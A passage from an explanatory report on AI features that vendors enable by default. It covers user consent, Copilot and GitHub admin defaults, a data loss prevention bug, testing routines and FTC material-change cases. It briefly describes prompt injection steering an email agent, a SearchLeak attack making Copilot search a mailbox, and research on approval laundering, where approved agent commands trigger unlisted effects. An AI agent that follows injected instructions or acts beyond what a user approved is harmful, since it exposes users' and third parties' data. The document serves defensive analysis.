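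A vendor could take this as evidence that the other 96 percent accept AI and that the complaints came from a vocal minority, though a critic could answer that the figures don't show what people want, because most never change any setting. Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI. He also reports that people were more likely to turn off features that felt like generative AI than ones like translation, so at least those who used the switch chose with some care.

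Research on defaults gives the critic some support. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, in which people chose a preselected option 27 percent more often on average. Suppose half of Firefox's users would keep the AI features if asked with nothing preselected. A default of average strength would raise that to about 64 percent, or 77 percent if the 27 means percentage points, and both are well below 96 percent.

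So either far more than half of users are content with the features, or the default was unusually strong. The second is quite possible, because people in an experiment on defaults often have the choice in front of them, while a Firefox user has to know that the switch exists and look for it. Results also vary a lot around the average. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, note that many of the studies found no effect or even the opposite one.

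A field experiment on search engines comes closer to the Firefox case because it tried to separate preference from inattention. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied US desktop users, 2,354 of them according to ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy. Three of their findings matter here:

- Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Most people who had stayed with Google apparently wanted it.
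- When the researchers switched Google users to Bing, many didn't switch back, which suggests that they weren't paying attention.
- Google users whom the researchers paid to try Bing thought better of it afterwards, and many kept it.

The same population showed both a real preference and a lot of inertia, and counting how many people changed the default could not have distinguished the two. The third finding supports the vendors, since people can like something they would not have chosen without trying it first. But those users knew they were trying Bing, so their experience was closer to a trial offer than to a feature that appears without their asking for it.

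Making people choose can change what they use. Takshashila's *Browser Choice vs Defaults* (2026) summarises a study of the choice screens that EU law requires on phones, in which many people chose a browser other than the preinstalled one.

### An experiment that could separate acceptance from inertia

Mozilla or Google could find out which of three explanations is right for a given feature by randomly assigning new users to four groups. The table shows roughly what share of each group would have the feature turned on after three months under each explanation.

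| Group | People want it | People leave any default alone | People like it once they try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, with a switch in settings | High | High | High |
| Off, with a switch in settings | Moderate | Very low | Very low |
| Must choose at set-up, nothing preselected | High | Much lower than the first group | Low |
| On for two weeks, then must choose | High | About the same as the third group | Much higher than the third group |

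The Firefox figures come from a group similar to the first, where every explanation predicts the same result. The gap between the first and third groups measures how much of the 96 percent is due to inertia. The gap between the third and fourth measures the effect the vendor describes, of users not finding features. With 10,000 users in each group, the margin of error on either gap would be at most about 1.4 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

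The vendor should also record whether people use the feature, because someone may leave a translation tool on and never translate anything. In a short survey, the vendor could ask people whether they know the feature is on, which would distinguish those who don't mind it from those who haven't noticed it. For office software, the vendor would need to assign whole companies to test groups, since an administrator's choice affects everyone in the tenant.

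Google already has weaker evidence of the same kind. Its smart features are off by default in Britain and on by default in the United States, so it could compare the share of users in each country who end up with them on. The countries differ in other ways, but a gap of, say, 80 percentage points would be hard to explain by differences in users' preferences.

Until a vendor publishes something like this, low opt-out figures show only that few people objected strongly enough to find the setting and turn the feature off. That is useful to know about a translation button, but it is not a good basis for letting an agent search someone's mailbox.

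### Settings that changed meaning

What a default setting permits can also change after someone has accepted it. Gmail's smart features existed long before Gemini. *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default* (Brinkmann, 2025) describes how Google added Gemini to them during 2025, so people who had accepted suggested replies now had a language model summarising their mail. When users complained that November, Google replied, as TechSpot reports, "We have not changed anyone's settings." That may be true, but part of the complaint is that the same setting now permits more. Google also said that it did not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. A lawsuit in the United States concerns these settings.

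In June 2025 Google told Android users by email that from 7 July, Gemini would be able to help with Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and phone utilities "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". The change therefore affected even people who had turned off that setting, which controls whether Google keeps a log of what they ask Gemini and uses it to improve its products. Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025) reports that the email alarmed people, who couldn't tell whether Gemini would now read their messages even though they had opted out. The email said they could turn the features off but didn't clearly explain how.

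9to5Google's *No, Gemini is not making a ‘concerning’ privacy change* argues that the change was good for privacy. Previously, people who turned the log off could not send a text or set a timer through Gemini. After 7 July they could do both with the log off, although Google still kept their conversations for up to 72 hours. Any app they had separately disconnected from Gemini stayed disconnected.

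That defence is right about what the setting was for, but turning off the log also kept Gemini from using WhatsApp, and some people may have turned it off for that reason. Neowin's *Google can now read your WhatsApp messages, here's how to stop it* says that Gemini could not normally read WhatsApp messages, but might view them with help from Google Assistant or the utilities connection. Google could have left the four connections off for everyone who had turned off the log and asked them once whether they wanted the connections, which would have required people who wanted timers to tap a button.

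### A setting that disappeared

Some of Amazon's Echo smart speakers had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which kept recordings of what people said off Amazon's servers. Amazon removed that choice on 28 March 2025. In an email quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, the company explained that new generative AI features for its assistant Alexa "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud".

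Amazon moved the people who had used the old setting to "Don't save recordings". The names are similar, but under the new setting the recording still leaves the home, so the owner has to trust Amazon to delete it, which the old setting did not require.

Amazon's defence was that less than 0.03 percent of customers used the old setting, according to SecurityWeek. But the setting worked on only three models, and only in the United States with the device set to English. If the percentage covers all Echo customers, most of them could not have chosen it. A fairer figure would count only people who owned one of the three models and knew about the setting.

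Amazon could have let those users keep the older, more limited Alexa on their devices, without the new AI features. It did tell them about the change in advance, and a company can't support every option forever. But a vendor that can't keep the older version available should say plainly which protections the replacement removes, so that people can decide whether to keep the device.

### People who never see the setting

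The account holder makes all these choices. When people turn on Workspace's smart features, Google says they agree to let it use "your Workspace content and activity". Much of the purchasing clerk's content comes from suppliers and others who don't get this choice. Google says it may also use the data to improve the features.

The usual argument against asking email senders for consent is that nobody needs the sender's permission to read a letter addressed to them, or to have an assistant read it. This is persuasive when the agent summarises one email for its recipient, because the sender wanted the recipient to know what it says. Asking every sender would also be impractical for someone who gets 80 emails a day.

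The reply is weaker when the agent does something a human assistant wouldn't, such as keeping a permanent summary of everything a supplier has written or passing the messages to another company's model. The supplier also bears some of the risk of prompt injection, since a stranger who steers the clerk's agent could get the supplier's prices, and the clerk can't consent to that risk on the supplier's behalf. The vendor and the clerk's employer can only limit what the agent keeps and where it can send it. Making Recall opt-in likewise didn't obtain consent from the people whose messages appear on a user's screen.

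Meetings are different because the other people are present and somebody can ask them for consent. When Google brought its note-taker to paying personal subscribers in June 2026, it said the tool works "with your permission", meaning the subscriber's permission. Other participants get a notice. In February, Google made the notice more prominent in the "green room", the screen people see before they join, and let eligible users stop the notes from there if the call had not yet started. In Teams, participants without a licence can only see the indicator.

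A notice lets people object, but not everyone is free to do so. A job applicant who sees that an AI is taking notes is unlikely to ask the interviewer to turn it off. It would help to put the notice in the invitation, because declining is less awkward before the meeting, and to let any participant pause the notes without giving a reason.

In August, Google's *Take Notes for me for in-person meetings is now available* (2026) announced that the feature had been extended to face-to-face conversations, where a user can start it from Meet on the web or a phone. People meeting in person don't go through a green room, so unless the user tells them about the note-taking, they may not know there is anything to object to.

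### What an approval prompt covers

An approval prompt, shown just before each action, is more specific than a setting. But the action may trigger others that the prompt doesn't list.

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which ask a developer for permission before they run a command. In one case, the agent asked to install a software project's dependencies, and the developer approved that exact command. The installer then ran a script that came with the project, and the script changed a file. Nobody had lied, and the record of the approval was accurate, but it covered only the first step. The researchers use "approval laundering" to mean this gap between what the record covers and what the approved command goes on to do.

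The researchers compared approvals with what happened in 111 cases, looking for six kinds of effect, such as changing files or using the network. When they counted only what the approval stated explicitly, 40 of the 111 approvals left out at least one effect. Adding general knowledge of what each type of command does reduced this to 17. Also adding details that the agent could have looked up beforehand, such as the project's configuration files, reduced it to 13. They chose cases to cover different mechanisms, so 40 in 111 is not an estimate of how often approvals leave out effects in everyday work.

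They also prove a limit on approval systems that see only the command. Suppose the same build command is harmless with one version of a script and fetches something from the internet with another. The system has to treat both versions alike, so it can't reliably allow the first and stop the second. A better model or a more careful user doesn't help, because they still lack the information needed to tell the versions apart.

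This matters most for prompts that offer "always allow". If a user approves a command and someone later changes the script it runs, the old approval still applies. An outsider who can edit the script can then run code the user never approved. A standing approval should lapse when anything the command relies on changes.

One remedy is to predict the effects and show them in the prompt. In a separate test on 17 workflows, the researchers' predictions caught most effects, and adding these predictions to the approval record reduced the number of effects it missed from 10 to 3. But their system asked for further approval in 17 of 18 cases, and people who see a prompt that often will soon stop reading it. About half of these requests added no new kind of effect. A stricter rule reduced the requests to 7 of 18 but let some unlisted effects through without asking.

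The researchers note that the same events follow when a developer types the command personally. With an agent, though, the product presents the prompt as a safeguard, and a company may later treat the record as proof that someone agreed.

The same gap can appear in office software. If the clerk approves "share the folder with the supplier", the supplier may also get every file that colleagues add next year. If the clerk approves a rule that forwards invoices to the accountant, the agent has permission to send hundreds of emails that don't yet exist. A useful prompt would list the outside people who gain access, and show what they can see now and later and when that access ends.

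### Matching the kind of consent to the feature

A vendor can choose the kind of consent based on how much the feature can access, whether the user can undo its actions, and who else it affects. If a feature fits more than one row below, the strictest row applies.

| What the feature does | Who else it affects | Suitable consent |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the item the user has open and produces text the user can discard | People mentioned in that item | On by default, with notice and a switch of its own |
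| Searches the user's mail, files or screen, or remembers what it finds | Everyone who has written to the user | Off until the user turns it on, and only if the administrator allows it |
| Records or transcribes a conversation | Everyone present | The host starts it each time, the others know beforehand, and any of them can stop it |
| Sends, shares, pays or deletes | Outsiders, often irreversibly | Off until the user turns it on, then approval of each action and its known effects |

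By this rule, Google could reasonably turn on Gmail's thread summaries and drafting tool by default, since they work on the message the user has open and don't send anything, but it was a mistake to tie them to inbox sorting. Automatic notes in Meet should have stayed off on every plan. The connectors to business apps should also be off by default, because they bring in records about a company's customers.

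If someone previously turned a setting off, the vendor should treat that as a refusal of everything the setting used to block, whatever its label was. Leaving a setting on or turning it on should count as consent only to what the setting did at the time. Google's Android change breaks the first rule and its expansion of smart features breaks the second, even though neither altered any user's settings.

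Users can't approve each action of an agent that works overnight while they sleep. Such an agent should be limited to actions they can reverse in the morning, such as drafting replies, sorting mail and proposing meeting times. Any message to an outsider can wait in the drafts folder until somebody has read it.

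## Setting and testing enterprise admin controls

People who use an agent at work can choose only among the options their administrator allows, and the administrator starts from the vendor's defaults. In a large company, there may be several layers of settings between those defaults and the switch in a purchasing clerk's own menu. Finding out whether the clerk has an agent requires checking every layer.

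### How the layers combine

Products differ in the details, but the layers usually work in this order:

1. The vendor ships the feature on or off.
2. The administrator for the whole company turns it on, turns it off or leaves the choice to the company's divisions.
3. A division's administrator chooses within those limits.
4. Either administrator may restrict the feature to certain groups of users.
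5. The user may have a switch, which works only if every layer above allows the feature.

If nobody explicitly chooses a setting, the vendor's default applies. Suppose an administrator sees that a feature is off and leaves it that way because they approve. The software has no record of that decision, so if the vendor later changes the default to on, the feature will turn on.

A minor setting in GitHub Copilot shows how this happens. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells Copilot as a coding assistant, separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It can review proposed code changes at several levels of effort. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that from 28 September the value "Default" would mean the more thorough Balanced level instead of Lite. Administrators who wanted to keep Lite would have to select it by name.

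Layers can also conflict. A company's enterprise account at GitHub may contain several organisations, such as one for each subsidiary, and a developer may hold Copilot licences from two of them. According to GitHub's documentation, the less strict organisation's setting applies for most features. If one subsidiary turns off MCP servers, which connect Copilot to outside tools and data, and another turns them on, a developer with licences from both can use them everywhere, even when working for the subsidiary that turned them off. If that subsidiary has promised its clients to keep such connections away from their code, the parent company has to turn the feature off for everyone or make sure that no developer holds both licences.

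For a few sensitive policies, the strictest organisation's setting applies. One of these policies lets Copilot index code stored outside GitHub, but only if every organisation explicitly turns it on. GitHub treats leaving this policy unconfigured as a refusal, although it now treats most unconfigured Copilot features as accepted.

### GitHub's change of default

In November 2025, GitHub fixed a fault in how Copilot policies for an enterprise account applied to the organisations within it. When an enterprise left a policy unconfigured, its organisations were meant to have the feature disabled, but some had been able to turn it on. After the fix, an unconfigured enterprise policy disabled the feature for its organisations, which GitHub said would keep policies restricted until the enterprise's administrator explicitly enabled or delegated them. To avoid interrupting work, GitHub didn't change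 the setting for organisations that had already turned a feature on. Two organisations under the same unconfigured policy could therefore have different settings, depending on whether they had turned the feature on before the fix.

In late July 2026, GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* announced nearly the opposite rule for AI models. Any generally available model on which administrators had made no choice would follow a new default policy, which GitHub shipped enabled. Administrators had 28 days, until 26 August, to change the policy before it took effect. GitHub then spread the start over several days, through 1 September, according to its *Global model policy generally available*, so the policy took effect at different times for different companies.

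GitHub next extended the rule from models to features. According to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), GitHub announced on 24 September that unconfigured features would follow a second default policy from 22 October. Administrators again had 28 days' notice, and GitHub again enabled the policy by default. The policy covers code review, MCP servers and the generally available features on one page of the settings.

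| The administrator's choice | Policies after the November 2025 repair | Models from 26 August 2026 | Features from 22 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit "off" | Off | Off | Off |
| Explicit "on" | On | On | On |
| No choice | Off, unless the organisation had already turned it on | On, unless the administrator changed the default policy | On, unless the administrator changed the default policy |

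According to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*, the new default excludes models still in preview, open-weight models (those anyone can download, such as DeepSeek and Kimi), and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If a company allows only models that keep data in a chosen region or meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, the default doesn't turn on any model that breaks that restriction. The default also excludes preview features and a setting that stores a developer's local sessions in the cloud.

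An administrator who read GitHub's announcement in November 2025 could reasonably have left features unconfigured to keep them off. Eleven months later, eligible features that were still unconfigured would turn on. GitHub gave notice of the change and added a settings banner that counted the eligible policies still unconfigured. Digital Matters found no complete list of the affected features in GitHub's announcement or documentation, so an administrator needed the banner to see how much would change.

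Every new model is unconfigured on the day GitHub releases it, so setting the existing models by hand isn't enough. Only the default policy, or a restriction such as FedRAMP, covers future models. Delegating the decision to organisations doesn't by itself block new models. The consultancy Convective points out in *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* that if the enterprise chooses "Let organizations decide", each organisation's unconfigured settings follow the default. Convective recommends "Disabled" for companies that don't yet have a process for reviewing new AI features.

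### The cost of turning the default off

GitHub made the change so that developers get the latest models without waiting for an administrator. Delays matter because vendors now retire models within months. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*, a November 2026 news article for IT staff, reports ten models leaving Copilot between 16 November and 18 December. GitHub's suggested replacements appear automatically where the default is on, but if an administrator has turned it off, somebody has to enable each one manually or developers lose a model they rely on without a replacement. KBY Technologies observes that this work falls on the companies that reviewed their AI tools most carefully.

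That is a good argument for replacing a model with its successor under the same terms, but a poor one for turning on MCP servers, which can give Copilot access to data and tools it never had before. GitHub could address most of its concern with a narrower rule that lets a replacement model inherit its predecessor's setting only if both come from the same company under the same data terms. Other new models and features would stay off until someone turned them on.

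GitHub said in August that it might also remove the state in which a model follows the default, and require administrators to explicitly decide on the policy. This would be better than either default, because an administrator who has never opened the policy page hasn't approved the setting.

### When the vendor merges two controls

An administrator's explicit choice lasts only as long as the vendor keeps that option. In August 2026 GitHub announced that, no earlier than 28 September, it would combine Copilot Chat on its website, Copilot Chat in its mobile app, and the cloud agent, which works on code on GitHub's servers. One policy, on by default, would replace their separate policies. Companies would no longer have a setting that let developers chat with Copilot but blocked the agent.

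The merger also changed how long GitHub keeps chats on its website, from 28 days to the life of the account. GitHub said it was moving chat to the system the cloud agent already used. Administrators could opt out, but their developers would then lose Copilot on the website and the mobile app. Administrators who had approved the chat because GitHub deleted its contents after four weeks would have to approve it again with the longer retention period.

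### Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A lot can change around a single setting. For example, in September 2025 Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude models in Microsoft 365 Copilot as an opt-in, and customers who used them had to accept Anthropic's own terms and data processing agreement.

Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, so Microsoft's contract with customers covered the models. On 8 December 2025, Microsoft added a new switch for the models to the admin centre. On 7 January 2026, it turned them on by default for most commercial customers, but not for those in the EU, the UK or the European Free Trade Association (EFTA: Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). The models were outside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, its commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Government customers got no switch because the models lacked FedRAMP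 certification.

European companies that had already opted in found the new switch set to off and had to opt in again. Microsoft can defend this because these companies had agreed to a different contract, and consent to old terms shouldn't cover new ones. But their records of the earlier opt-in, perhaps including a signed approval, were now out of date. Most customers elsewhere got the models without opting in, under their existing contract with Microsoft.

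Microsoft then added a second setting for European and British tenants only. It let Copilot use Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer, even if the main setting was off. *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, by the Spanish IT company Everywan, dates the second setting to 3 April 2026. Microsoft states that the setting is on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026, and tells administrators of older tenants to look up their default in the Message Center, where it posts notices of changes. Everywan notes that two similar companies could have different defaults because one signed up in February and the other in April.

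At least some older tenants got the "on" default too. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a Microsoft notice telling existing customers that the setting is enabled for their tenant and will take effect on 4 May unless they change it. Microsoft would then process their data outside the EU Data Boundary, although it said it would not store any there. Microsoft appears to have left the main Copilot setting off in Europe in January because of where the data would be processed, but four months later it accepted processing outside the boundary by default for two widely used programs.

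The documentation did not make clear how the two settings combined. The second setting was probably a limited exception to the main "off", so an administrator who wanted no Anthropic models probably had to turn off both. The second setting was locked whenever the main one was on, so it would never have had any effect if it also did nothing when the main one was off. However, Microsoft also wrote that Anthropic's models were "no longer available" without Anthropic as a subprocessor, which suggests that turning off the main setting turned off everything. A test in Excel would have been more reliable than either reading.

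### What changes on 9 December 2026

On 5 November 2026 Microsoft announced that it would bring Claude inside the EU Data Boundary. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Microsoft executive vice president Lamanna (2026) wrote that this would happen by the end of the year. Lamanna added that the setting was off by default in the EU and EFTA, and that administrators could turn it on. A reader could have concluded that a company that didn't want Claude didn't need to do anything.

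That was out of date within days. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reports that on 9 December Microsoft will turn the models on for every EU and EFTA tenant that has made no choice. It will respect an explicit "off", and companies that have already enabled the models for certain groups will keep those settings. In the first week of December, the main setting is still off for European companies that never changed it, and they have until 9 December to choose "off" explicitly. They can also turn the models off later, but some employees may have used them by then.

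| Date | Tenant outside Europe, no choice made | EU or EFTA tenant, no choice made |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Off | Off |
| 7 January 2026 | On | Off |
| 4 May 2026 | On | On in Excel and PowerPoint for tenants with that default |
| 9 December 2026 | On | On for all users |

Microsoft is also retiring the setting that limits Claude to its office programs. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) explains that companies with this setting will move to "All users" unless they make a new choice beforehand. Microsoft turned the setting on for some of them in the spring, so they never chose it. Others may have chosen it to keep Claude out of everything else, and Microsoft will widen their access too. It would have been safer to move these companies to "No users" or ask them, as Microsoft did with the European opt-ins in January.

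*Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same date for British companies. The UK is in neither the EU nor EFTA, so these companies should check where Microsoft will process their data rather than assume that the boundary covers them. Everywan found that the boundary also excludes EU customers who bought Microsoft's Multi-Geo option, which stores data in several regions.

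A separate setting covers Anthropic models that require Anthropic to keep data, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Microsoft leaves it off everywhere, and the December change doesn't affect it. Everywan, citing Microsoft's documentation, writes that Anthropic stores most inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and for up to two years if its classifiers flag a possible breach of its rules. GitHub excluded Claude Fable 5 from its default for a similar reason. Both vendors seem willing to turn a model on for everyone if their own data terms cover it, and to ask first otherwise.

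### A policy that Copilot ignored

An admin control can fail even when it is set correctly. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that had a sensitivity label in companies whose data loss prevention (DLP) policy should have stopped it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was rolling out by 10 February. Some accounts, including a column on the website of the US radio station WFMD, say the fault began on 21 January, but it may have started before customers noticed it. Office 365 for IT Pros asked whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change.

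The policy seems to have worked normally in other folders, so a company could have tested it with a labelled email in the inbox, seen Copilot refuse to use the email, and concluded that its confidential mail was safe. Sent Items is an obvious place to test, since it keeps a copy of every confidential message an employee sends, and Office 365 for IT Pros wondered how Microsoft's own testing had missed the problem.

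Labels also don't work the same way in every app, because a label is only a tag and each app has to apply the rules attached to it. The rule that Office 365 for IT Pros describes covers emails and Office or PDF files, so it may not protect a chat message or meeting transcript that repeats the contents of a labelled document. A rule that works in Copilot Chat may also fail when someone opens the same document in Word and asks Copilot for a summary. Administrators have to test each combination of content type and app separately.

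### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told reporters that the fault gave nobody "access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience". It didn't disclose how many organisations the fault affected.

The first claim is probably true. The user had written the emails, they were in the user's own mailbox, and no colleague gained access to them. This may somewhat reassure anyone who feared that Copilot had shown confidential mail to other staff.

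But companies buy this policy to keep Copilot from processing certain material at all, perhaps because of a promise to a client, even if employees can read that material in their own email. Copilot processed it anyway. The policies were intact only in the sense that nobody had altered them. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, Underhill (2026) more accurately calls the incident a failure of policy enforcement.

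The failure also had possible consequences that Microsoft didn't address in its reply. A summary of a confidential email could remain in the user's interaction history after the fix. A user might paste the summary into an unlabelled document. And an attack like SearchLeak, which got Copilot to search the victim's mailbox, could have reached labelled messages that the policy was supposed to keep from Copilot. Nobody has reported that any of this happened, and Microsoft published the fault as an advisory, which usually indicates limited impact. Still, a company that relied on the policy would need its own logs to find out what Copilot had read.

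### A routine for testing controls

The administrator first sets every control explicitly, even if its current default suits the company. They should record the value, the reason, the date and who decided, then set the default policy for future features. If the product can restrict models by type, such as by banning those that process data outside a region, the restriction will cover new models that a list of names would miss. Everywan also recommends checking who can change the settings. If five people hold Microsoft's Global Administrator role, any of them can change a setting without telling the others.

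The next step is to plant test items that Copilot should refuse to use. Office 365 for IT Pros did this with a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. The policy worked, but the answer still revealed that such an email existed, which a company planning a secret takeover might consider a failure.

A fuller set for the clerk's company might look like this:

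| Test item | Where to put it | What Copilot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled email about an invented project | Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, a subfolder, the archive | Withhold the contents |
| Labelled Word and PDF files about the project | A SharePoint site and OneDrive; repeat with the Word file open | Withhold the contents |
| Unlabelled email about a second invented project | The same mail folders | Answer from the email |
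| Unlabelled file about the second project | A site hidden from Copilot | Find nothing |

Each copy should contain a different made-up figure, so that if one leaks, the tester can see which. The unlabelled emails check the test itself. If Copilot can't find them either, its search may not have reached that folder yet, and its failure to find the labelled ones doesn't show whether the policy works. The tester should question Copilot from an ordinary employee's account and in every program where staff can use it.

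Microsoft changes Copilot on its own servers, often without a version number that customers can see, so an administrator can't easily tell when to repeat the test. It should therefore run after every announced change and also on a fixed schedule. A weekly run that included an email in Sent Items would have caught CW1226324 within seven days after it appeared, provided that the fault affected the test account. The test needs only a handful of items and questions, so the company can automate it and have it alert someone when an answer contains one of the planted figures.

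The company needs logs to catch the failures that tests miss. It should save a dated copy of its settings because, as Everywan remarks, a screenshot taken today doesn't show last week's settings. It also needs a record of which labelled items Copilot used, for whom and when, kept for longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed. Microsoft never published a number for the February 2026 exposure, but with that record the company could have counted its own. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* describes a feature GitHub added in November 2026 that can send records of Copilot's activity to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. The same update included a scan for leaked passwords and keys, but administrators have to turn the scan on themselves, so they should check for protections that are off by default as well as features that are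 on by default.

Somebody also has to read the vendor's notices often enough to act on them. Everywan suggests assigning the job to a named person and setting aside an hour a month. An hour may be enough time, but monthly reading is too infrequent. GitHub gave 28 days' notice of its default policies for models and features, so a similar notice could appear the day after a monthly review and take effect before the next one. Weekly reading would leave at least 21 days to decide. Microsoft's European customers had at most 34 days between Lamanna's post, which still described the old default, and 9 December.

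Finally, the company should plan how to shut the agent down. The plan should name who can do it and include responses to problems of different sizes, from disabling one supplier's models to turning off the whole assistant. Microsoft warns that some features may stop working if a customer disables Anthropic, and GitHub's merged policy removes chat along with the agent, so the company should rehearse the shutdown to see what staff lose. The rehearsal should also measure how long the change takes, which may be longer than an administrator expects. Hiding a very large SharePoint site from Copilot, for example, can take over a week. After the rehearsal, the planted questions should get no answer in any program. A shutdown doesn't erase the answers and summaries the agent has already stored, so the plan must cover those separately.

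A small company won't have time for all of this, but it would get most of the benefit by turning off new models and features by default, putting one labelled and one unlabelled test email in Sent Items, and having one person read the notices.

### Blocking built-in AI altogether

Some institutions have decided not to rely on such controls. In February 2026 the European Parliament turned off built-in AI features, such as writing and summarising assistants, on the work devices of its members and staff. Its IT department could not guarantee the security of data that some of these features sent to outside servers, and was still working out how much they sent. Members could still use their ordinary email, calendars and documents.

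The Parliament's caution is understandable. Its members handle messages from constituents and confidential negotiating papers, and if it didn't know what a feature sent out, it couldn't make a sound choice between the feature's settings. A block is also much easier to test than a DLP policy, because the tester only has to check that the assistant is missing, not that a policy works for every label, folder and program.

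Everywan argues against switching everything off by reflex. Employees who would have used the features lose the benefit, and because no dashboard shows that loss, nobody weighs it against the risk. A block may also push some of them to paste work documents into an AI service on their own phones, where the employer has no labels, no logs and no contract with the vendor. An institution that blocks the built-in tools should tell staff which tool they may use instead, or at least find out whether they are using others.

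Administrators also need to keep blocks up to date, because a vendor can add a feature under a new name, with a new switch that is on by default. Turning off everything on last year's list won't block that feature. NTNU took a more gradual approach, using a trial to find out what it had to fix before giving Copilot to everyone. A trial suits an organisation that expects to want the agent eventually. A full block makes more sense when the organisation can't yet find out what data a feature sends elsewhere. It should set a date to review the block, because the vendor will probably have changed the feature by then.

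## Judging a material change under United States law

Admin controls let a company refuse an agent, but the vendor may have needed permission before turning it on. In the United States, the answer depends largely on whether adding the agent was a material change, meaning a change in data handling that would matter to a person's decision to use the product. The country has no general federal privacy statute, and the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it.

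### Deception and unfairness

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people about something that would affect their choices. Breaking a stated promise is the clearest example, but leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

A practice can be unfair even if the company never promised anything. The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) uses the standard three-part test. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

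Suppose a shop promises never to share its customers' addresses. Sharing them anyway would deceive its customers. If the shop deletes the promise first, sharing the addresses complies with its current policy, but the FTC has called it unfair to apply a new policy to addresses collected under the old one.

Companies have more freedom with data they collect after a change. This helps an email vendor less than it helps a shop, because most of the mail an agent can search on its first day predates the agent.

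### Gateway Learning

Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products to parents through its website. In its 2001 privacy policy, the company promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and not to give anyone information about children under 13. It also promised to announce material changes on the site or by email, and to let customers opt out.

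In April 2003 Gateway began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's gender and age range. It didn't rewrite the policy to allow sharing until 20 June, and it went on renting the older data until about 1 July. It posted the new text without telling customers about the change.

The FTC charged that it was deceptive to rent out the data despite the old promise and to change the policy without announcing it. It charged separately that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. Howard Beales, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The FTC described the case as its first over a material change to a privacy policy.

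The FTC's final order made Gateway give up the $4,608 it had earned. Gateway also had to get opt-in consent before sharing the older data or applying any later material change to data it already held. This went further than Gateway's own policy, which had promised customers only an opt-out.

### Facebook

The Facebook case is closer to a retrofit because Facebook changed what existing privacy settings did. *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, which reprints the complaint and order, says Facebook had told users they could control who saw their profiles. In December 2009, Facebook made some profile information public, including lists of friends, and overrode users' earlier choices to hide it. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information, and those blocks stopped working for the newly public items.

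Unlike Gateway, Facebook gave notice, requiring every user to click through several screens. There, it promised "more control" and offered to keep the user's "Old Settings" for ten types of information. It said that some information would be public, but not that it would override users' existing choices. The FTC charged that the notice was deceptive and that making the change without informed consent was unfair. Getting every user to click through a notice isn't enough if the notice omits what they are losing.

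The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to get a user's "affirmative express consent" before sharing their non-public information with a third party in a way that materially exceeded their settings. Facebook first had to explain the sharing somewhere other than in its privacy policy. It also had to run a privacy programme and submit to outside assessments every two years for 20 years. A member of the public had asked for 30 days' notice of policy changes instead. *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012) includes the FTC's reply that the order went further than advance notice alone.

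Another charge was that Facebook let apps read more than they needed. Facebook had said that an app would get only the information it required to work, but a quiz about a television show could often read a user's relationship status. A vendor that says its agent reads only what it needs is making a similar promise.

### 1Health

1Health, previously called Vitagene, sold DNA tests and health reports. Until April 2020 its policy let it share customers' information only in narrow circumstances, such as with their doctor or the testing laboratory. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Action Against 1Health.io for Inadequate Protection of Genetic Data* (2023), a law firm's summary of the case, says that changes in April and December 2020 allowed sharing with pharmacies, supermarket chains and supplement makers, among others. The new policy also covered people who had already sent in their DNA.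 According to the complaint, 1Health did not notify them or ask for their consent.

The FTC's June 2023 announcement lists the kinds of company that might receive the data but doesn't mention any actual transfer. This suggests that the FTC may treat a retroactive change as unfair before a company has acted on it.

The FTC's final order required 1Health to pay $75,000, have laboratories destroy old DNA samples, and get customers' affirmative express consent before sharing their health data. The payment also settled charges about poor security and broken promises to delete data, so it doesn't show what the policy change alone would have cost.

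### How much weight these cases carry

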